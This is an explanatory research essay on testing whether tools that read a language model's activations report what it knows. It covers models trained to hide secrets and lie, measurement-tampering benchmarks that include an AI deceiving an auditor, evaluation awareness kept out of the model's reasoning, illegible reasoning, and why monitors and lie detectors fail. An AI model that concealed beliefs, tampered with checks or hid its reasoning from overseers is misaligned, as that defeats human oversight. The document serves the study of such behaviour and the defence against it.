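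However, this is evidence only against a simulator of those particular people. The engineer knows all 20 tricks, and a reporter that imitated someone equally well informed might be right 85% of the time. Against that reporter, the same results favor the translator by a factor of only about 1.2. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If all 20 use the same trick, a reporter that detects it will get them all right, and the 20 cases may provide little more evidence than one.

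Someone has to know the answers to score a test like this, so researchers can't test a reporter directly on facts that nobody knows. They have to look for substitutes.

### Knowledge hidden from the evaluator

Researchers can instead use questions that they can answer but the source of the labels gets wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contains the name Bob. Bob makes the first digit of every sum one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78, and he says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

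They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. Alice's prompts can't show whether a probe has learned to detect the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because these are the same. For Bob they differ. The researchers measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

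The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them, so the activations usually still contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

The results depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without looking at Bob's prompts, taking the earliest one where the probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at any other layer. This matters because someone asking a question humans cannot answer would have no correct answers to use in choosing a layer.

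They also built an anomaly detector that records the outputs of the probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions and flags new patterns that look unusual. It doesn't translate anything, but it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 without learning from any examples of Bob's behavior.

Alice's answers are true, but they are also what a well-informed person would say, so a probe that detected "what Alice would say" would score as well on this test as one that detected the truth.

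One way to separate truth from opinion is to test models on falsehoods that people once believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a probe for truth with a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in a past era from falsehoods they didn't. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so the models seem to represent whether people believed a statement separately from whether it is true. The paper acknowledges, however, that the truth probe might be tracking how plausible a statement sounds. A simulator of a modern person would also pass this test, because people today know that the old beliefs are false.

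### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the vault example because it gives the training method only measurements, which may be wrong. One of its four datasets recreates the vault in Python. Each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. The three measurements that follow are how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond".

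All three measurements can look right when the diamond is gone. In one example, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements look right and the diamond is there.

The training data for the vault has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted examples are built from simple actions that never lead to tampering. About 40% of the untrusted examples are real positives and 10% are fake positives, but the data doesn't show which are which. A small language model first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn that model into a classifier that ranks real positives above fake ones.

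One technique uses obvious tampering to learn to detect tampering that is harder to spot. If the measurements in an example disagree with each other, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. A probe was trained to distinguish such examples from trusted ones, then applied to examples where every measurement looked good. This was one of four techniques that beat the simple baselines on the vault programs.

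It was also the best technique on a second dataset, of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditor instead. But it was far from perfect there. A probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the activations contained the information, but the techniques missed most of it. Some probes trained only on trusted stories even ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. On a dataset about whether code that passes its tests is correct, no technique came close to a model trained on the true answers.

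Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering in the vault programs themselves, so a technique may exploit patterns that real tampering wouldn't have. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and what counted as the truth. The technique that learns from disagreement also needs tampering that sometimes fails, because tampering that always succeeds leaves no inconsistent measurements to learn from.

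### Planted secrets

Researchers can also train a model to hide something, as in the secret-word tests of activation oracles. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of such models. In one family, some models give advice suited to a woman and others give advice suited to a man, but all deny knowing the user's gender.

Before looking for the secret, the researchers checked that the models used it. On questions whose answer depends on the user's gender, the trained models did about as well as the original model when it was told the gender. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and guessed the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which had no secret, and the output generally didn't help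 the auditor. The useful signal therefore came from the secret.

The most effective methods didn't use activations. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, the auditor found the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three families. A translator should have to outperform this method before anyone credits it with revealing otherwise inaccessible information. Interpretability tools did worse when the auditor asked about the secret directly, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret in its computation.

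The way researchers plant a secret can also make it too easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues didn't mix unrelated conversations into the training data for two of the families. This biased the activations toward the secret all the time, which made the tools look unrealistically effective.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that already has it.

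Activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in the distilled ones, and 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's ordinary late-stage training. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to read across quirks and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Cywiński and colleagues had used, sometimes made a quirk harder to find and sometimes easier.

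Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. But a tool's good score on one planted secret doesn't predict its score on the same secret planted differently, let alone on one that nobody planted. The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with its original version, which an owner with only one predictor can't do.

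A translator should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests this with invented people and things. A model that hasn't trained on the invented material can't know anything about them, so a method that detects such knowledge in such a model is producing a false alarm.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a related control. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner mentions a real detail of the crime among similar false ones and watches for a sign that the suspect recognizes it. The researchers looked for a signal of recognition in a language model's activations. The signal was present when the model concealed what it knew, and it fell to the level for unknown items when further training had removed the knowledge. The test can therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, but only if the examiner can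 include the right item among those tested.

### Planted beliefs

Planting a belief in a model is harder than planting a secret word, because researchers may not know whether they have succeeded. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways to mislabel a false statement as a lie. A model trained to give false answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead, without representing the answer as false. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. If researchers label any of these cases as lies, a perfect detector will appear to fail.

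One precaution is to establish what a model believes before asking it to say otherwise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) has a model answer each question five times as an ordinary assistant, keeps the questions on which its answers agree with the facts, and then asks it to play a character who denies those facts. This gives a reasonable label, but only for facts that people already know and the model normally states.

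*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One was the female version of the gender model from Cywiński and colleagues, which still assumed that the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. For example, a model asked to translate a sentence into French reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and then denies it. The better of their two base models acted on the intended gender in 78% of new situations, which is some evidence that it had learned more than a habit.

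They tested lie detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
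| Replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs, so the test favored a detector that reads it. They point out that the problem is general, because a test can include only hidden beliefs that researchers have confirmed, and confirming one requires a method that can already detect it.

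A model's beliefs may also change from one conversation to the next. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They cite findings by the UK AI Security Institute that show why a model's silence isn't enough to conclude that it hasn't recognized a test. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

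Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test or the symbol in its reasoning. When the system prompt said it was a model with this habit, it produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam but in only 14.8% of ordinary conversations. When the prompt also said that this was not a test, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where they tried it. The symbol therefore labels whether the model recognized each conversation as a test.

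They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it, using tools built on the original model. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. The best of 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely, reached 0.72, and the best activation-oracle readout reached 0.63. Even these modest scores overstate how well the tools performed, because the researchers picked the best version of each tool after seeing the results.

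A test needs a baseline that uses only the text, as one benchmark shows. Its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A tool that detected only the word would have appeared to read the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that a reader could pass without using any activations.

The symbol is an imperfect label because it responds to signs that a prompt is an exam question, but not to the suspicious requests that also led the original model to mention being tested. Training has also tied a belief that was supposed to be silent to something visible in the output. Donnelly and colleagues think this makes their case easier than one in which the belief leaves no trace, but none of the tools was reliable even here.

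### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can imitate the step from answerable questions to unanswerable ones by training on easy questions and testing on hard ones. In their most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. On average, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 92% for the sentiment of reviews but only 40% for science questions. Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for truth without labels, recovered an average of 54% when it learned from the same easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all of Alice's questions.

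More recent results are less encouraging. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder factual tasks, including some that involve counting how many cities in a list belong to a given country. This was true however the prompt was worded.

A low score on hard questions can mean that the probe has failed or that the model doesn't represent the answer. Researchers can check by training another probe directly on the hard questions. In the counting tasks, such a probe reached an AUROC of nearly 1 on the easier version but only about 0.8 on the harder one, so the model may not represent the harder answers as well. The nearly perfect score doesn't necessarily show that the model counts, because each list in the easier version had only two cities and the model might have just checked whether both were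 in the country.

The reason a question is hard also matters. In the addition dataset, hard sums are those with larger numbers, and a person with enough time could do them. A linear probe can't do arithmetic, so its success there is meaningful. But a powerful reporter could pass the same test by working out the sums itself. Its success would show that it isn't limited to what people can do quickly, but it could still be limited to the concepts people have. With enough time, people could follow a thief shuffling a thousand boxes, but they would lack the concepts to understand an attack that uses an undiscovered fact about transistors.

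Researchers could get closer to the transistor case by holding out a whole kind of mechanism from training. For example, they could train the reporter only on thieves who block or cover the camera, then test it on thieves who alter the software. The researchers would still understand the held-out mechanism, but the reporter would have to recognize a theft hidden in a way it was not trained on.

### Finding errors without knowing the answers

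People can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing any of the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general rule that if some questions are related in a way P, their true answers must be related in a way Q. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

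Fluri and colleagues applied such rules to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who is winning, so a beginner could confirm that a changed rating is an error. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of them, by more than 0.25 for 0.6%, and by more than 0.75 for 0.02%.

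Large errors were rare, but a deliberate search for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Giving Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The owner of the vault could test a reporter in the same way, by rewording a question or showing the same scene from two cameras. A contradiction would prove the reporter had made an error, but consistent answers would be much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a human simulator that reasons carefully is consistent too.

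*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared several forecasting systems' consistency with their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Some of the consistency measures correlated strongly with accuracy, so they can help rank forecasters before the outcomes are known. But all these systems were predicting the same events, while a simulator and a translator answer different questions.

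Making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report that AI forecasters now compete with human experts but still contradict themselves, and that simple ways of forcing their forecasts to agree can make the forecasts worse. They improved both consistency and accuracy by training another model to examine the reasoning behind related forecasts.

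### Outcomes revealed later

Unlike most questions one might ask a reporter, forecasts can eventually be checked, so nobody has to know the answer when the reporter gives it. The owner of the vault could record the reporter's answers today, then have a jeweler examine the diamond in a month. The examination must come after the model's training data ends, or the model may have learned the result. Comparisons of forecasters have the same problem, since a model with more recent training data has an advantage unrelated to skill.

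A later outcome shows whether an answer was true, but not whether it was a correct translation, since the thief may have fooled the predictor too. The owner should therefore also have the predictor forecast the result of the jeweler's examination. If it predicts that the jeweler will find glass, but the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, that is strong evidence against the reporter, whatever the jeweler finds.

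The cases that come to light may also be unrepresentative. If no jeweler can recognize a fake, no one ever corrects the mistake, and the owner needs the reporter most in cases like this. A reporter that predicts what people will eventually conclude would do well on all the cases that come to light.

### Answers that carry their own check

None of these substitutes is necessary when the person asking can check the answer directly, because they then don't need to trust the system or share its concepts. A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can verify every step and reject any that are wrong, however strange or sophisticated the system that produced them. Similarly, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found.

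A reporter can't supply this kind of proof that the diamond is on the pedestal. It may give reasons, but those are further claims about cameras, locks and thieves, which somebody has to check against the world. Mathematics helps only once those claims are settled. For example, a programmer might prove that the vault's software never opens the door without the right code. The proof wouldn't show that the door works as the software assumes, or that "closed" in the program means what the owner means by a closed door, which is itself a question of translation.

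The owner can still make some claims easier to check by asking the reporter where to look. It is hard to verify that a camera feed is fake, but if the reporter's answer is that there is a device on the cable behind the third camera, someone can go and look. The explanations that led Anthropic's researchers to the partly translated training examples were useful for the same reason.

This works much better for reports of a problem than for reports that nothing is wrong. A report of tampering can include a place and a method, which the owner can check. Without a reported problem, the owner has nowhere in particular to look and has to rely on the reporter's track record.

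### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with quick tests that can rule a reporter out, and to run the slow ones only on reporters that pass. The table lists the tests in one such order, with the strongest claim that passing each would support.

| Test | What a pass permits the owner to say |
|---|---|
| Compare the reporter with a model that has the same input but no activations, and ask both about things the predictor can't know | The reporter gets something from the activations, and it doesn't report knowledge that isn't there |
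| Score it on several thousand ordinary labeled cases | On cases like these, its error rate is probably below 0.1% |
| Search deliberately for contradictions between its answers | A search of this size found no errors of these kinds |
| Plant cases where the labelers are wrong, using many unrelated tricks | It isn't imitating these labelers |
| Plant secrets and beliefs, using several training methods and base models | It can find facts of this kind when they got into the model in these ways |
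| Test it on harder questions and on a kind of tampering absent from its training | Its skill extends at least this far beyond its training |
| Record its answers to real questions and wait for the outcomes | It was right about real cases that nobody could judge at the time |

The owner should stop adjusting the reporter before testing it on the planted cases. If they use those cases to choose a layer or a training method, they need new cases to measure the result. If a test depends on the predictor containing a fact, the researchers should also check that it does, either by training a probe on the true answers or by editing the activations and seeing whether the predictor's behavior changes.

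How useful a pass is also depends on what the owner plans to do with the answers. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses of a lie detector. A detector used as one of several audit tools only needs to be right more often than chance, because its alarms prompt further investigation. It would have to be much more reliable to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal" with 95% confidence. They consider the first use plausible with current methods and the second far beyond them. If a reporter that had passed every test in the table reported a theft, its owner would have good reason to open the vault and look. If it reported that the diamond was safe from a plan nobody understood, the owner would still be relying on its answer in a kind of case that none of the tests had included.

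## Measuring whether translation gets harder as models grow

Whether a translator ends up needing more computation than a human simulator depends on the growth rate α, which nobody appears to have measured directly. But if translation gets harder as predictors grow, it should affect at least four things researchers can measure, though each can also change for other reasons.

| What to measure | If translation gets harder with size | What else could cause this |
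|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest reader that reaches a fixed accuracy | It rises | Larger models have longer activations, so even the simplest reader has more weights |
| Drop in a reader's accuracy from easy questions to hard ones | It widens | The model doesn't represent the hard answers |
| Share of the activations that a description leaves unexplained | It rises | The tool that writes the description is too small or badly trained |
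| Similarity between the model's concepts and people's | It falls | The model learned from different data or for a different task |

### Whether models come to share concepts

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data. If this is right, a larger model's concepts depend less on the particulars of its training and may be closer to ours. But models could also converge on concepts that no person has.

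Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. For each of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, they found the 10 pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model and the 10 captions with the most similar activations in the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbors that belong to the same pairs in both lists. By chance it would be 10/1,023, or about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher, though scores with the vision model DINOv2 reached only about 0.16 out of 1.

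Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and found that part of the trend was an artifact. The problem mainly affects measures that use all the distances between items, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables with one row of activations per item and the average subtracted, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If both tables contain only independent random numbers, with n rows and d columns, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero. With 1,024 items, the score is about 0.2 for activations of length 256 and 0.89 for activations of length 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this inflation, but the score still makes wider networks look more alike than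 they are.

Depth adds to this because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that pictures and captions no longer match, then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They do this many times and set a threshold τ at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. If the raw score is s, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.2.

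After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the measure based on shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they agree more about how far apart items are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since one compares the identities of neighbors and the other compares distances.

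Even real convergence may not help a translator much. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Randomly initialized networks were even more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity must come from the architecture. The shuffling test can't rule this out, because it only checks whether two sets of activations are related at all, and the activations of two untrained networks are related when both receive the same text.

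If models converge only in how they encode their input, that convergence helps the human simulator but not the direct translator. The picture tests have the same limitation because captions mostly describe what is visible. Two models could agree completely about which photographs look like a given photograph of a diamond, even if only one of them represents whether the diamond is real.

### Similarity to human concepts

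Earlier, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) compared vision models with people directly in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, using a large set of judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For a model, the odd one out is the image that remains after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model could match them only about two thirds of the time.

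A model's size and architecture made almost no difference to how well it matched people. Its training data and task mattered much more. Concepts such as food and animals were well represented, but others, such as royal objects, were not.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a linear map on the human judgements, which substantially improved the match. So the low scores overstated how hard these models were to translate. Two world-models can look different even when a short translation between them exists.

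Later work has shown that developers can train models to represent things more as people do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements to adjust vision models, which made the models' similarity structure more like people's and improved their performance on other tasks. We therefore can't infer what larger models have to be like from a trend across existing models of different sizes.

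The best-known negative result for language concerns reading times. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives it in context, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People read surprising words more slowly. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that, in three families of models, surprisal from larger models fitted people's reading times worse, even though those models predicted text better.

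Much of this has to do with how much text the models were trained on. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced the effect to rare words, which large models with a lot of training data predict better than people do. A person who has rarely seen a name slows down when reading it, while a model that has memorized the passage assigns the name a high probability. This difference in knowledge can arise without a difference in concepts.

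Earlier studies had taken probabilities only from a model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi and colleagues took them from internal layers, and larger models then fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. As with the activation oracles, where one reads in a model can matter more than the model's size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of brain-scanning studies, also finds that the evidence broadly supports the idea that scale and ability make models more similar to people.

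### Truth directions and harder questions

Probes for truth gave the clearest early sign that translation can get easier as models grow. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple true and false statements. In the larger models, a single direction separated true statements from false ones across more subjects, so a probe trained on one subject worked better on others.

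If a model represented the truth of statements about cities, numbers and translations along three unrelated directions, a translator would need three rules. If a larger model uses one direction for all of them, the translator needs only one rule, and α for this kind of question would be negative over that range of sizes.

The three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the quantity of data can't explain the difference. But a probe can't separate true statements from false ones if the model hasn't learned which are true. Part of the improvement may come from larger models having learned more facts, rather than from their representing the same facts more simply.

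The statements were also easy. More recently, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes trained on simple facts worked poorly on harder tasks. To learn whether this drop in performance shrinks or grows with model size, researchers would have to give the same easy and hard questions to models of several sizes, and count only the questions whose answers every model represents. Otherwise, a probe's failure on a small model that represents none of the hard answers would look like a translation problem.

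### What descriptions of activations leave out

The closest existing measurement of how fast the difficulty grows with model size comes from sparse autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reports results from autoencoders trained on models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, always allowing 32 features per activation. For larger models, reaching the same reconstruction error took a larger dictionary (the autoencoder's set of features), and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly.

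Even the largest dictionaries left out a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with a reconstruction from a 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the autoencoders of the time typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute. This was easy to miss because papers tended to report the loss on a linear scale. The last improvements in a model's loss take the most compute, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

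This doesn't show that α is positive, because the dictionaries had to describe everything in the activations. A larger model represents more things, so a full description of it would be longer even if each fact were just as easy to translate as before. The owner of the vault needs only the features relevant to the diamond.

In 2026, several researchers argued that dictionaries had been used to solve the wrong problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes that researchers can understand a network's own neurons without a dictionary. After auditing the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up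 to trillions of parameters.

In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. We can't infer from the jump to 90% how interpretability depends on model size, because the tools, the models and the definition of "interpretable" all changed in between. Cammarata warns that the figure also depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

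The vision experiments are better controlled. Cammarata trained versions of one image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that they were broadly interpretable at every size. A small network might have one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

But a translator may still get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Suppose a network ten times larger has ten times as many car neurons, each with a clear meaning. A translator that finds cars by listing those neurons is also ten times longer, which means α = 1. A translator can stay short only if the network still combines those neurons into a general representation of a car, or if the neurons share a feature that a single rule can pick out.

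*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recounts that Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a model and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The post notes that nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether such results hold for those laboratories' unpublished architectures. Even neurons that people can understand may be only moderately good at detecting what a text contains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

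### Translators that grow with the model

Researchers have built activation oracles and natural language autoencoders for models of many sizes, but comparing them doesn't directly show whether translation gets harder as models grow. In both methods the translator starts as a copy of the model under study, so it grows in proportion to that model whether or not translation requires a larger one.

Training the oracle for the 70-billion-parameter model took Karvonen and colleagues nine times as many chip-hours as training the one for the 8-billion-parameter model. Allowing for the somewhat different chips, training compute rose about in proportion to model size, which looks like α = 1. But it rose this way because they used a copy of each model as its oracle. An 8-billion-parameter oracle might have been enough for the larger model too.

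Researchers can also compare how well these copies perform. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got good reconstructions for three Claude models, from the small Haiku 3.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6, so reconstruction did not get drastically worse with scale. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, unsupported claims were less common for the larger models than for the smallest. This improvement could come from the verbalizer, which also grew. A larger language model stores more knowledge and writes better, so it may guess more accurately what a text was about.

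The secret-word tests by Torrielli and colleagues pointed slightly in the opposite direction. When the oracles chose from a list, they were less accurate for the larger of the two Qwen models and the larger of the two Gemma models. Both larger models also belonged to a newer generation, so they differed in training as well as size. When the oracles answered freely, they did better on the larger Gemma model.

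### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the easiest translation to get. It seems to be getting less reliable, though the main cause may be training rather than model size.

Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct final answers, which does not directly encourage readable reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 reasoning models and found that most produced some passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. Claude models were the exception. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible passages seemed to have helped the models reach their answers.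 But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be correct.

Size alone does not seem to make reasoning illegible, since the Claude models' reasoning remained legible. Something in how developers train their models probably accounts for much of the difference.

A model can also solve problems without writing down the steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

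This means that more capable models leave more for an activation reader to find, and that a reader trained on questions about written text has less text to learn from. None of this measures how hard the activations are to translate.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which works on some of the largest models, had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. In an update published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favors work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

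Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it could measure progress.

These decisions are more relevant to complete explanations than to translation. A complete explanation has to cover every mechanism in the network, so it could become unmanageable while a translator for one question stayed small. "Tractable" also doesn't mean that α is low. The translators Anthropic has described are as large as the models they read, and still produce reports with false details.

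### An experiment that would measure the growth rate

To measure α, researchers would need predictors that differ in size but in as little else as possible. The Pythia language models come fairly close. The main series runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the developers trained all the models on the same text in the same order and saved versions throughout training. A simulated world would be better for the vault question. Researchers could train predictors on its camera footage alone, so that the predictors learned no human descriptions, and the researchers would still know where every object was.

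Researchers would then choose a fixed set of questions and check, with probes and by editing activations, that each predictor represents the answers. They would have to drop any question that the smallest predictor fails, because otherwise the results would confuse how hard a predictor is to translate with how capable it is.

The number of weights in a reader would be a misleading measure of how hard translation is. If a network's width and depth grow in proportion, its number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of its width. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its size would grow as the cube root of the network's number of parameters, giving α ≈ 0.33 even if the fact were equally easy to read in networks of every size.

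Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a better measure, which counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. The reader trains on a first batch of labels, then assigns probabilities to the possible labels in the next batch. Sending each correct label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the reader assigned to it, so a label assigned 99% takes about 0.014 bits and one assigned 50% takes 1 bit. The reader then trains on both batches and predicts the third, and so on. If the reader can learn a fact from a few examples, the total number of bits is low, however long the activations are.

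The same family of readers should be used for predictors of every size, so that a translator doesn't grow merely because someone built it by copying a larger model. Each size also needs two comparison readers. One sees only the footage and shows what it takes to reason directly from it. The other is attached to an untrained predictor and shows how much the reader can do by itself, as the flexible maps on randomly initialized Pythia models did.

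To separate the effect of size from that of ability, researchers could compare a small predictor trained for a long time with a large one that stopped training early and predicts equally well. If the larger one's concepts are still harder to translate, its size is the likely cause. Researchers could then repeat the measurements after reinforcement learning, with size held fixed, to see how much the training method adds to the difficulty.

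The growth rate is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of the cost to the logarithm of the number of parameters:

log(cost) = constant + α × log(parameters)

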